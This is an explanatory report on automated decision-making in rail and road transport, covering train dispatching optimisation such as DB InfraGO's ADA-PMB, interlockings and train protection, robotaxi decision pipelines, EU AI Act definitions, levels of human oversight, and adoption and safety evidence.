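# Automated decisions in rail and road transport: where AI is used, how safe it is, and when people must decide

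## What transport systems decide and how much of it is automated

Railways and road authorities use software to make decisions about running trains and managing traffic, or to help people make them. Some of this software proposes a timetable or an order of trains and leaves the choice to staff, while some drives a metro train or a taxi with nobody at the controls. Engineers began to automate parts of this work in the nineteenth century, long before anyone spoke of artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the equipment that protects passengers today still follows simple, fixed rules. People in the field disagree about newer software, which learns from data or searches through thousands of possible plans. Some want it to decide alone wherever it performs better than staff, others want it to recommend while a person decides, and others would keep it out of safety equipment until its makers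 have proved it safe.

### Months, minutes and seconds

Transport decisions differ in the time available to make them and in the consequences of a mistake. Decisions about investment and timetables take months or years. A bad one wastes money or leaves a region with poor trains for decades, but people have time to examine it before construction begins.

AI plays a small advisory role in such choices. Mott MacDonald's *Decarbonising railways with artificial intelligence* describes the engineering consultancy's Rail Decarb tool, which helps transport authorities choose which stretches of a line to electrify. The software divides the line into short cells, marks each as electrified or not, and scores the resulting plan on its net present value, its journey time and the years it needs to offset its own carbon emissions. A genetic algorithm then drops the low-scoring plans, combines features of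 the good ones into new plans, and repeats the process. In 2021 a prototype ran 18,000 scenarios in seven weeks for Transport Scotland, on a line whose options the agency had already studied. The consultancy gives no figure for how much better the software's plans were. The user sets the weights for cost, carbon and speed, and different weights can change which plan scores best.

There is little research on such uses. *A literature review of Artificial Intelligence applications in railway systems* (Tang, De Donato and colleagues, 2022) covers about 139 papers from 2010 to 2020. Most of the research was on maintenance and inspection, with little or none on transport policy. The review does mention a system that Toshiba built to improve timetabling at Greater Anglia, a British train operator.

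Dispatching happens over minutes. When traffic departs from the timetable, a dispatcher decides the order and routing of trains over a line or region, and a poor decision spreads delay from one train to many. *DISPLIB* (2025), which presents a library of test problems for dispatching software, reports that a group of people in a central control room usually makes these decisions manually. *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* (2026) calls dispatchers' decision support tools "very limited". Dispatching is difficult partly because there are so many options. Ten trains that all need the same junction can pass it in 3,628,800 different orders, and each order has effects at the next junction.

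Some control rooms have software that helps staff make decisions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. The Rail Control System of the Swiss Federal Railways shows live traffic and offers routing options. The German railway's automatic dispatching assistant, ADA-PMB, makes recommendations to a person, who decides.

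Driving and braking decisions must be made within seconds, and an error can kill. A car at 50 km/h covers about 21 metres in the 1.5 seconds a person may need to react. The best-known AI systems make decisions of this kind. A robotaxi, such as those Waymo runs in American cities, carries passengers with no driver on board. The OECD's *AI in mobility*, a study of AI in European transport, describes how software in such a car merges the signals of cameras, radar and laser sensors, detects objects, locates the car on a map, and then chooses lane and speed and applies the brakes. The software does this without human approval. Traffic lights fall between dispatching and driving in the time they allow, since a controller may adjust the length of a green phase from one cycle to the next.

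### One late train

One late train shows how these decisions connect. Suppose a regional train is due to enter a stretch of shared track at 10:00 and leave it at 10:15. A faster express is due to enter at 10:08 and leave at 10:18. Trains can't overtake on this stretch and must stay three minutes apart. Today the regional train arrives at 10:06.

If the dispatcher sends the regional train first, it leaves the stretch at 10:21 and the express, stuck behind it, leaves at 10:24, both six minutes late. If the dispatcher holds the regional train, the express runs on time, but the regional train enters at 10:11 and leaves at 10:26, eleven minutes late. Holding the regional train therefore causes less total train delay, eleven minutes instead of twelve. But if the regional train carries 400 people and the express 200, holding the regional train causes more passenger delay, 4,400 passenger-minutes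 instead of 3,600. The better order depends on which measure of delay the railway has chosen, and faster computation does not settle that choice.

The dispatcher's decision goes to a signaller, who sets routes and is responsible for safe train movements in a local area. On many lines, software requests routes based on the timetable, and the signaller steps in when the plan changes. Each request goes to the interlocking, a rule-based safety system that prevents conflicting routes. The interlocking checks that the points are in the right position, locks them, and checks that the track ahead is clear and no other route crosses this one before it allows the signal to show green.

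Now the driver moves off, and automatic train protection supervises the driver. This equipment brakes a train that exceeds its permitted speed or distance, whoever or whatever is driving. Its core is a braking curve. If a train can slow at a rate *a*, its speed at a distance *d* from the point where it must stop can be at most

$$v = \sqrt{2ad}$$

If the braking deceleration *a* is 0.7 metres per second squared, a train 500 metres from a red signal may run at no more than about 95 km/h, and a train at 160 km/h needs 1.4 kilometres to stop. Real equipment adds margins for gradients, slippery rails and the delay before the brakes take effect.

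If the dispatcher picks the worse order for trains, passengers arrive minutes late. If the signaller requests a route across the path of another train, the interlocking blocks it. If the driver misses a red signal, train protection applies the brakes. In normal running, software that advises the dispatcher can therefore be badly wrong without putting two trains on the same piece of track, because the interlocking and train protection guard against collisions.

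That separation is incomplete. When a track sensor fails, staff may have to authorise a train by radio to pass a red signal, and safety then depends on what two people tell each other. Neither the interlocking nor train protection normally detects a person or a fallen tree on the line. Roads have even less protection of this kind. A traffic-light controller contains a fixed-rule device that prevents crossing streams of traffic from getting green lights at the same time, but nothing outside the car stops a driver who ignores a red light. The software in a driverless car therefore has to keep people safe as well as get its passengers there on time.

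### Rules, optimisation and learning

Nearly all of this software is sometimes called AI, but its parts use different techniques and offer different guarantees. An interlocking follows fixed rules. Engineers write down every condition explicitly, so they can check, sometimes by formal proof, that no combination of requests produces two conflicting routes.

Mathematical optimisation is a search for the best plan under stated constraints. For the late train, the software would minimise

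$$\sum_i w_i D_i$$

where *D* is the delay of each train and *w* the weight that the railway gives it, under the constraint that either the express follows the regional train by three minutes or the other way round. With two trains a person can do this on paper. With two hundred, a solver cannot try every order, so it also calculates a floor beneath which no plan can go. If it has found a plan with 110 minutes of delay and proved that none has fewer than 105, the dispatcher knows that the plan is within five minutes of the best possible. The proof covers the model only: if the regional train in fact needs eighteen minutes for the shared stretch, the "best" plan may be a poor one.

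In machine learning, engineers fit software's behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. Nobody can list the conditions under which a patch of pixels is a cyclist, so developers train a network on many examples. They can measure the network's error rate, but they have no proof that it will work correctly, and the measured rate applies to situations like those in the test. Existing dispatching systems rely heavily on operations research, the field that includes optimisation, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues. Interest in machine learning is growing, especially in a form where many software agents learn by trial and error in a simulated railway.

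One product may combine all of these. A learned model can predict how long a train will stand at a platform, and an optimiser can use the prediction to order the trains, while an interlocking still checks every route. This is roughly as far as railways have let machine learning go. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that strict standards and regulations currently confine railway AI to uses that are not critical to safety. They work for Alstom, a train manufacturer that would like to sell such systems, so they have little reason to understate the technology's progress. On the road, by contrast, learned software already helps decide when a robotaxi brakes.

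### Where European law puts the boundary

Whether an optimiser counts as AI is disputed in European law, and the answer affects which legal duties apply. The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, in 2021, included search and optimisation methods in its list of AI techniques, alongside machine learning. Critics objected that the list would cover a great deal of conventional software, according to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026).

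Legislators dropped the list from the final Act. *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Amendments in 2026 changed the Act's definition of a safety component but not its definition of an AI system. *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage, excludes systems that only execute rules "defined solely by natural persons". Conventional interlockings and conventional train protection are not AI systems under that test. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give self-driving cars as an example of AI.

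The Commission's guidelines are unclear about optimisation. Paragraph 39 counts "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software AI. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods, even if they use machine learning to do so, and paragraph 48 excludes classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a decent solution quickly. On a literal reading, a solver that orders trains could be AI, while a learned model that only makes the solver faster could be exempt. Rail Decarb, which its makers sell as AI, could fall inside or outside the definition.

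*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), criticised an earlier release of the guidelines in February of that year. It objected to a sentence in which the Commission accepts that the excluded methods can infer but denies that they go beyond "basic data processing". Under Recital 12, the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing, so the objection is sound. The sentence remained in the final text of July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter.

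Poretschkin's more orderly test is how far data determine the path from input to output. At level 0 people fix the whole path. At level 1 data only set the numbers in a formula that people chose, as in a simple regression that predicts delay from the weather. At level 2 data determine which ready-made formula is used. At level 3 they determine the structure, as in a decision tree, and at level 4 they also determine the features the software uses to represent the world, as in the neural networks of a driverless car. Levels 3 and 4 fit the Act's definition well, but whether the lower levels do is debatable. The scale covers only learning systems, so a pure dispatching optimiser falls outside it. In transport, naming the technique is more useful than calling a system "AI", because the technique indicates what kind of safety evidence anyone could supply.

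### Who is on board and who can step in

Railways describe automated driving with the Grade of Automation (GoA), a scale that Tang and colleagues attribute to the International Association of Public Transport. The road industry uses the levels defined by SAE International, an engineering association.

| | Rail: GoA | Road: SAE Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver drives on sight | Driver does all the driving; the car may give warnings |
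| 1 | Driver drives; train protection can apply the brakes | Car steers or controls speed |
| 2 | Train runs and stops by itself; driver starts it and watches the track | Car steers and controls speed; driver watches the road |
| 3 | No driver in the cab; an attendant rides on board | Car drives in set conditions; driver takes over on request |
| 4 | No staff on board | Car drives without human fallback within set limits |
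| 5 | No such grade | Car drives anywhere |

Grades of Automation (GoA) for trains and SAE levels for road vehicles use similar numbers but mean different things. GoA describes which tasks remain with staff on the train and doesn't specify how the other tasks are automated. Lille could open a driverless metro in 1983, decades before neural networks could recognise a pedestrian, because a train on a closed track needs to recognise very little. An SAE Level 4 car drives on open streets and must handle whatever appears there.

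Level 4 automation is possible because the system only has to work within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, without snow. The developer does not guarantee that the system works outside its domain, so the car should stop or refuse the trip there. A safety record therefore applies only to the domain in which it was measured, and good results in one sunny city are little evidence of safety on a mountain road in winter. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues want railways to define operational design domains too, and list this among the fields that need work before AI can comply with railway standards, along with robustness and explainability.

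The automation scales do not specify what a person outside the vehicle, such as one in a control room, can do. Human oversight takes three forms. Under approval, the system waits for consent, as when a proposed order of trains takes effect only once the dispatcher accepts it. Under veto, the system acts unless someone stops it, as when software sends the new order to the signalling system after two minutes if nobody objects. Under monitoring, the system acts while a person watches and can step in later. Robotaxi companies use monitoring and add remote assistance, in which staff at a distance advise a car that requests help, normally without steering it.

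The European Commission treats a recommendation that software applies automatically as a decision. By that standard, a system is advisory only if a person approves its recommendations, so changing one setting can turn a dispatching tool from an advisory system into one that makes decisions, even if the algorithm stays the same. The time available also limits what kind of oversight is possible. An investment plan can wait for a parliament to approve it, and a dispatcher can usually take a minute to review a recommendation, but an emergency stop leaves no time for approval. Letting software drive therefore means accepting that people will only monitor the decisions with the gravest consequences, or not oversee them at all.

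### How much of it is in use

Few transport firms in Europe use AI so far. The OECD, using Eurostat data on companies with ten or more employees, reports that 8.1% of transport and storage firms in the European Union used some form of AI in 2024, up from 5.2% in 2021. This compares with 10.6% of firms in manufacturing and more than 40% in information and communication. Transport firms that had AI used it most often for administration. Fewer than 1% of firms in the sector used autonomous machines such as self-driving vehicles or drones. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, from the EU's open data portal, reports that 20.0% of firms across all industries used AI in 2025 and lists transport and storage among the sectors that remain "generally below 12 %".

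Countries vary widely around this average. In 2024 the share was 23% in Belgium, where ports and logistics are important, 11.5% in Germany, 5.3% in France and 2.5% in Poland. Sweden's share rose from 3.7% to 15.5% in three years. The OECD attributes the low average to the cost of refitting vehicles and signalling that last for decades, the need for track owners, operators and authorities to coordinate, and legal and public resistance to opaque software where lives are at stake.

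These percentages are a poor measure of how many journeys AI affects, because a national railway and a haulier with ten employees each count as one firm. The OECD also warns that such surveys may miss AI that reaches transport through public contracts or infrastructure authorities.

安 (2026), in *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作*, a report for the business outlet Yicai, quotes Liu Yan of China's National Railway Administration on a system that combines video and radar to detect people and objects on high-speed lines. The system addresses one of the gaps that interlocking and train protection leave. It uses 56,000 cameras at tunnel mouths, bridge ends and other key points, and by April 2026 staff had dealt with nearly 310,000 valid alarms. Liu gave no count of false alarms or missed intruders, so these figures show the system's scale but not its accuracy. At work sites, AI also checks whether track workers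 wear helmets and stay inside their boundary, and protective devices warn them by voice and vibration when a train approaches. The administration now plans national guidance on "AI + railway" and more support for laboratories that work on self-driving trains, among other things.

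## The case for letting the machine decide

Robotaxi developers and some railway engineers want software to act without waiting for a person to approve. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a driving system matures only when it alone is responsible for the car, because supervising drivers unconsciously smooth over the odd situations that engineers need to learn from.

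An Austrian Federal Railways project aims to move train dispatchers "from active control to passive supervision", according to *Real Time Intelligence* (2026), a collection of research posters from Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research body. The project's prototype gives dispatchers a veto. It marks each conflict between trains on a map, next to a countdown to automatic action. A dispatcher who disagrees can pause the automation, compare the alternatives and confirm one. In simulation, the software resolved conflicts among up to 79 trains in under 10 seconds, against a limit of 120. *Automated and Cross-Border Rail Traffic Management*, also from Europe's Rail, compares this kind of veto to supervising an aircraft's autopilot. Europe's Rail plans tests in real operation from 2027.

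German engineers also cite speed. *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025), from the German rail sector's digitalisation programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, describes a learned system that schedules up to 41 trains around Magdeburg in under 30 seconds. Classical methods needed more than an hour for 35 trains. The learned system's success rate was 94%, so a railway that relied on it would need another method for the remaining cases. The programme's *Autopilot for Interlockings* (2025) argues that such software will revise its decisions too often for staff to enter them by hand, so the link to the interlocking must become automatic. Such frequent revisions would also leave staff no time to approve each decision.

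Driverless metros are the oldest working example for those who favor letting the machine decide. These metros still have staff, and *Automation in Railway* describes a new job, remote train operator, in which a person can drive a train from a control room when something goes wrong.

The argument for letting machines decide rests on five premises: people cause many crashes, machines don't tire or drink, one fix can reach a whole fleet, waiting for perfect systems causes avoidable deaths, and control rooms are short of staff. How far the first three hold depends on how the software works.

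### How a driverless car decides

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 40 km/h and a woman stands at the kerb 25 metres ahead, looking at her phone. The car's path begins two metres from the kerb, so at a normal walking pace she would enter it about 1.4 seconds after stepping off.

A self-driving car first has to sense the people around it. On a Waymo, lidar (a sensor that times reflected laser pulses) measures their shape and distance, cameras detect colours and signs, and radar measures speed and works in rain and fog. A stored map already contains the kerb and the lanes, so the car can use more of its computing power on things that aren't on the map.

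Next, the software has to recognise the woman at the kerb. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that merges the three sensor streams over time and identifies objects, such as a pedestrian with a position and a direction of movement. A second network, trained on images and text, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Waymo finds models like the second too slow for real-time control, so the faster first network has to recognise her.

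The software then predicts what she and everyone else nearby will do. She may wait or she may step out, and the car needs a plan that is acceptable in both cases. A textbook planner gives each candidate path an expected cost,

$$\sum_k p_k C_k$$

where *p* is the probability of each possible future and *C* the cost of the path if that future happens. Say the planner counts hitting her as a million times worse than a second's delay. If it puts the chance of a collision at current speed at 1%, it will slow down. If it puts the chance at one in ten million, it won't slow down even for a second. A bad prediction can therefore be as dangerous as failing to see her.

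Finally, the software generates a path, and a separate onboard layer checks it against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop", but it also uses AI. Engineers can't check every condition in it the way they can with an interlocking.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at about 40 km/h. If the software takes half a second to detect her and start braking, and the car slows at 6 metres per second squared, it stops after about 16 metres, nine metres short of her. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 17 metres before braking and hits her at about 17 km/h. These figures are illustrative, but they show why developers care so much about reaction time.

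Some developers reject this division into steps. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but engineers can diagnose a failure more easily when they can inspect the detected objects and predictions behind it.

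Whatever the design, if a sensor fails or the car reaches the edge of its operational design domain, it must bring itself to a safe stop.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the US accident investigators' preliminary account, describes an accident in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old left a car near her school and hurried into the road from in front of it, beside a large SUV. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the Waymo to the kerb.

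Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so by these figures the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that the human driver would have.

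But the comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), noted that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The car was below the 25 mph limit, although a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 metres before the crash site. Fast braking is an advantage, but a careful parent might have anticipated the danger and been driving more slowly before the girl appeared.

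### What the 94% figure means

Supporters of automation have often said that human error causes 94% of crashes. The figure comes from a US government survey that assigned each crash a "critical reason", usually the last failure in the chain of events. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) points out the survey's own caveat that this reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". If a driver misjudges a gap at a junction with poor sightlines and fast traffic, the critical reason may be the misjudgement, even though a roundabout would have prevented the crash.

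NHTSA nevertheless used the figure in a section of its website promoting automated vehicles. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, called this "dangerous", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. She objected that it diverted attention from road design and vehicle safety features. Streetsblog interviewed her for *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) after the agency had removed the figure.

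The weaker claim, that people contribute to most crashes, still holds. Smith (2013), in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, attributes about 90% of crashes "at least in part" to human error, but adds that automation moves some error from the driver to the designer. Suppose human error does contribute to 94% of crashes, software prevents four fifths of those, and it causes new crashes equal to 15% of the old total. Crashes then fall by 60%, not 94%. Surveys of human mistakes don't measure how many crashes software would prevent or cause. Developers now have better evidence in their own crash rates. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*).

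Software is also never drunk or tired, but it makes other kinds of mistake. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate", Thirumalai told Axios, and a car can't undo a mistake by trying again. Where a person has to watch the automation, that person may get tired instead. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) examined how Swedish train drivers' work would change once trains ran and stopped by themselves, and found that drivers would be more exposed to underload, boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. This objection is strongest against partial automation, and robotaxi developers cite it as a reason to remove the driver altogether.

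### One fix, one fault

A driver who has a near miss at a junction learns from it, but other drivers don't. Waymo tries to use each such event to improve how all its cars drive. An AI model it calls the Critic searches driving records for poor behaviour. The company then generates better responses to the same situations, trains the driving software on them and tests the result in simulation. If the new version passes a safety review, the whole fleet can receive it.

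A fault in an update can spread just as widely. If 1,000 human drivers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of misreading a new road sign, on average one of them will misread it, and rarely will more than four. If 1,000 cars run identical software with a one-in-1,000 chance of misreading the sign, the average number of errors is the same, but usually no car makes the mistake and occasionally every car does. Developers can reduce this risk by sending an update to a few cars first, provided those cars encounter the situation that exposes the fault.

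Fixes don't always work, either. Sataua reports that Waymo changed its cars' behaviour after incidents at freeway construction zones in May 2026, but that three cars still entered the same closure on 5 November. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that constant updates make a safety record harder to interpret, because today's software may differ from the version that drove most of the recorded miles. A company that claims its software changes quickly therefore can't treat its old record as proof of how the current version performs.

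### The price of waiting

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known figures for the argument that delaying automated cars leads to more deaths. For their report, *The Enemy of Good*, they modelled US road deaths in 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast people would adopt automated cars, how fast those cars would improve, and how driving would change without them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these scenarios.

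| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at the start | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Introducing them early saves more lives in every scenario over the long term and in most scenarios over the short term.

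The initial 10% advantage contributes little to these totals. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If automated cars drove 5% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would save about 185 lives a year. At 80% of the miles and 90% safer, they would save more than 26,000. Nearly all of the benefit depends on the cars improving and people adopting them. The model assumes that early use speeds up the improvement, and Waymo would agree. If small test fleets and simulation could improve the cars equally fast, waiting would lead to fewer extra deaths.

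Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative" in Medical Xpress' *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017), and noted that there was no agreed way to compare the cars with human drivers. The model assumes the 10% advantage, which a regulator would have to establish. Kalra also warned that one crash could cause a backlash large enough to halt the industry, and thought the right threshold lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Her husband was president of an automated-vehicle company at the time. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.

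Contrary to the model's assumption, consumers could not buy such a car in 2020. Companies instead introduced robotaxis city by city. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. If the same reduction held for deaths, it would exceed the 90% that RAND called nearly perfect. RAND's case for tolerating immature cars is therefore largely irrelevant in the cities where Waymo now operates. It matters more for newcomers without such a record, and for roads and weather that no company has yet mastered.

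### Empty desks in the control room

Staff shortages give railways a different reason to delegate. ProRail, which manages the Dutch network, reported in 2021 that it lacked about 60 of the 650 signallers it needed. Signallers must know their own stretch of line in detail, so colleagues can't easily replace them, and where no signaller is available no trains can run. Shortages had led to cancellations on 12 days in about a year. In October 2025, ProRail again had too few staff when several controllers called in sick on the same day, according to NL Times (2025).

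Recruitment can also fill signalling jobs. Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, says staffing in its signal boxes has averaged 100% since the beginning of 2026, as reported in osna.fm's *Deutsche Bahn Secures 100% Staffing at Signal Stations, Alleviating Long‑Standing Shortages*. But EVG's *Notizen des BesHPR Juli 2026* (2026), staff council notes from a German rail union, still describe recruitment as a central challenge and mention programmes that retrain people from other careers as signallers.

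Automation does not always save labour either. ProRail tested semi-automatic trains, linked to its traffic management system, with 28 operators in a simulator. The traffic and network controllers had more work than before because their procedures and software did not fit the new trains. But four Swedish dispatchers had less work in a simulation when they used a tool that only gave them advice. Both trials, presented in posters from Europe's Rail, are small, but they suggest that a staff shortage is a reason to buy well-designed software, and not necessarily to let it act alone.

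The hardest case for the staffing argument is the accident at Urda, Spain, on 28 October 2026. A Renfe train ran into an Iryo train, and at least 68 people died. Bustos (2026) reports in *Spanish traffic controllers call for more staff and resources* that the line's train protection system had failed before a controller mistakenly authorised the Renfe train to move again. Controllers had demonstrated earlier that month for 15% to 20% more staff, and their representatives say they work beyond their capacity when equipment fails. The infrastructure manager, Adif, had just recruited 203 controllers, but they will not be ready until May 2027.

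Supporters of delegation can fairly argue that software would relieve such overworked staff of routine decisions. But dispatching software needs reliable information about where trains are and which routes are safe, which it may not have when signalling equipment fails. If a railway automates normal running and cuts control room staff to match, fewer people will be on duty for such failures, and they will have had less practice directing trains themselves.

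## The case for AI that recommends and people who decide

In most railway control rooms, a person decides the order of trains, and software, if there is any, only suggests what to do. Supporters of this arrangement accept that a computer can compare more plans than a dispatcher can, but they want a person to approve each change. They argue that staff often know things the software doesn't, and that dispatchers who make decisions every day are better prepared to keep trains moving when the software fails.

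ADA-PMB, the German dispatching assistant, works this way. It belongs to DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn subsidiary that manages the German rail network. Engineers there began developing it in the laboratory in 2016 and first tried it in live traffic in October 2020, according to Richta's *Automatische Dispositionsassistenz auf Grundlage Produktionsmodell Betrieb ADA-PMB für mehr Pünktlichkeit* (2023).

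Zieger and Richta (2025) explain the method in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*. Both work for DB InfraGO, so this is the makers' own account. They write that control rooms could already detect automatically when two trains would need the same track at the same time, but dispatchers often resolved these conflicts from experience or by following a prepared scenario.

### From a snapshot to a set of options

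Each run of the software begins with a snapshot of the traffic, which includes the track layout with every signal and stopping point, any closures, the timetable, the latest train positions and the routes that the interlocking has already set. The software then considers only the trains in one area over a short period, often the next 20 minutes, because too much can change after that. On single-track lines with few passing places, it has to look further ahead.

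Next, the software lists the routes each train could take, marks the ones that exclude each other, and adds speed profiles. For example, a train can pass a signal at full speed, or stop there and accelerate again. In Zieger and Richta's small example, one route between two main signals has ten profiles. Five such stretches could give a single train up to 100,000 combinations.

To save time, the software gives the solver hints about where to search. Traffic changes little between one run and the next, so simple rules first check which parts of the previous plan are still usable. Where the previous plan is not usable, a machine-learning model predicts the train's speed profile. Engineers trained this model on past traffic situations and the plans the optimiser found for them.

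The learned model brings a modest benefit of up to about 10% better performance, according to slides by Richta (2025) for a railway technology colloquium. Her team also tried a model that predicts whether two trains should swap places, but it made no significant difference and they don't use it. Machine learning only provides hints, which the solver doesn't have to follow. A wrong prediction can therefore waste computing time, but it can't produce a plan that breaks the solver's constraints.

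### Two trains at a junction

The software then turns the options into a mixed-integer optimisation problem, in which some variables, such as times, can take any value, while others must be whole numbers. Whole-number variables suit yes-or-no choices, such as whether a particular train goes first.

Suppose a regional train reaches a junction at 10:10, on time. An intercity from another line reaches it at 10:11, four minutes late. Trains must pass the junction three minutes apart, and neither train can make up time afterwards. If *t* is the time at which each train passes, in minutes, the textbook way to write the choice is

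$$t_I \ge t_R + 3 - M(1-x)$$

$$t_R \ge t_I + 3 - Mx$$

where *x* is either 0 or 1 and *M* is a very large number. If *x* is 1, the intercity must pass at least three minutes after the regional train, and *M* makes the second line so easy to satisfy that it has no effect. If *x* is 0, the order is the other way round.

With only these two trains, the regional train should go first, because that causes six minutes of delay instead of eight. But suppose a third train has to wait at the end of a single-track section until the intercity comes out. If the intercity is four minutes late, the third train also leaves four minutes late. If the intercity is six minutes late, the third train misses a gap in the traffic further on and ends up nine minutes late.

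| Delay in minutes | Regional first | Intercity first |
|---|---|---|
| Regional train | 0 | 4 |
| Intercity | 6 | 4 |
| Total for two trains | 6 | 8 |
| Third train | 9 | 4 |
| Total for three trains | 15 | 12 |

The best way to resolve a conflict between two trains can change when a third train is considered. German engineers learned this from an earlier system, which used fixed rules to resolve conflicts between two trains at a time. *Automatische Dispositionsunterstützung mit ADA-PMB* (Richta, Rittner and Große, 2022) reports that dispatchers found the earlier system useful in a year-long field test in 2011 and 2012. It never went into regular use for dispatching, although its algorithms have supplied drivers with speed advice since 2018. The newer system, ADA-PMB, considers all trains in its area together.

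The solver minimises the total delay at customer stops and takes the priorities of trains into account.

### Sixty seconds and ten per cent

Anyone can compare the totals for three trains by hand, but for a whole area the solver uses a method called branch-and-bound. It splits the problem into cases, such as "regional first" and "intercity first", and calculates for each case a delay that no plan in it can beat. If that minimum is higher than the delay of a plan found elsewhere, the solver can drop the case without examining the plans in it.

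The solver has 60 seconds, because the trains keep moving while it searches. On city railways, where trains run at similar speeds, Richta gives a target of less than 30. When the time is up, the software uses the plan only if it is provably within 10% of the optimum. By the usual definition, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{D_{\text{found}} - D_{\text{bound}}}{D_{\text{found}}}$$

where *D*<sub>found</sub> is the delay in the best plan so far and *D*<sub>bound</sub> the proven minimum. If the best plan has 120 minutes of delay and the solver has proved that no plan has fewer than 110, the gap is 8.3% and the plan passes. If the solver has only proved a minimum of 100, the gap is 16.7% and the dispatcher gets no advice from that run, even though the plan may in fact be the best possible. Zieger and Richta mention a typical target: at least 90% of runs at peak times should meet the 10% limit.

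If the plan passes, the software compares it with the latest train positions, because the snapshot is now out of date, and tries to keep to the planned times and speeds. It then turns the plan into recommendations to let one train overtake another, change the order at a merge, use another track, or move the place where two trains pass each other. Each recommendation shows the trains involved, the location and the time left to act. Dispatchers can anonymously give it a thumbs up or down.

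The 10% guarantee covers only one area over a short period. The optimisation problem grows faster than the number of trains, so engineers have to divide the network into areas. The six areas that Zieger and Richta list handle between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day. If the plan for one area has a fast train overtake a slow one, but the plan for the next area is still based on the old order, the second plan may hold a third train for far too long. Neighbouring areas therefore exchange results, but it may take several runs to make their plans consistent, and the combined plans may still not be the best for the network.

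Like any such proof, the guarantee is only as reliable as the data in the model. Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* (2025) reports that accurate information about maintenance and track closures is critical.

### Why the makers rejected a purely learned dispatcher

Other German engineers want machine-learning software to produce the whole schedule, as in the Magdeburg project. Zieger and Richta ruled this out for ADA-PMB. They argue that it is hard to explain why such a system chose a particular plan or to prove that the plan is the best. They add that pure machine learning usually has difficulty with lines that carry a mix of city, regional, long-distance and freight trains.

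The law requires DB InfraGO to treat all train companies equally, including those that compete with other parts of Deutsche Bahn. If a dispatcher makes a rival's train wait for a Deutsche Bahn express, the rival may reasonably ask why. Richta and colleagues conclude that DB InfraGO must therefore be able to justify every dispatching decision objectively, which rules out most machine-learning methods.

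An optimisation model makes equal treatment easier to prove because people write down its objective and constraints. Richta (2025), in *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb*, calls provable equal treatment a main reason for putting optimisation at the core of ADA-PMB. DB InfraGO disclosed the method to the Federal Network Agency, Germany's rail regulator, which checks the system for bias towards Deutsche Bahn's trains.

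A learned dispatcher could pick up such a bias without anyone intending it. If human dispatchers had slightly favoured Deutsche Bahn's expresses for years, a neural network trained to copy their decisions might copy the favouritism too, and nobody could find it by reading the network's millions of numbers. Deleting company names from the training data might not help, because a train's speed, stops and timetable often reveal who runs it. In an optimisation model, the same favouritism would have to appear as a weight or a constraint that the regulator could see.

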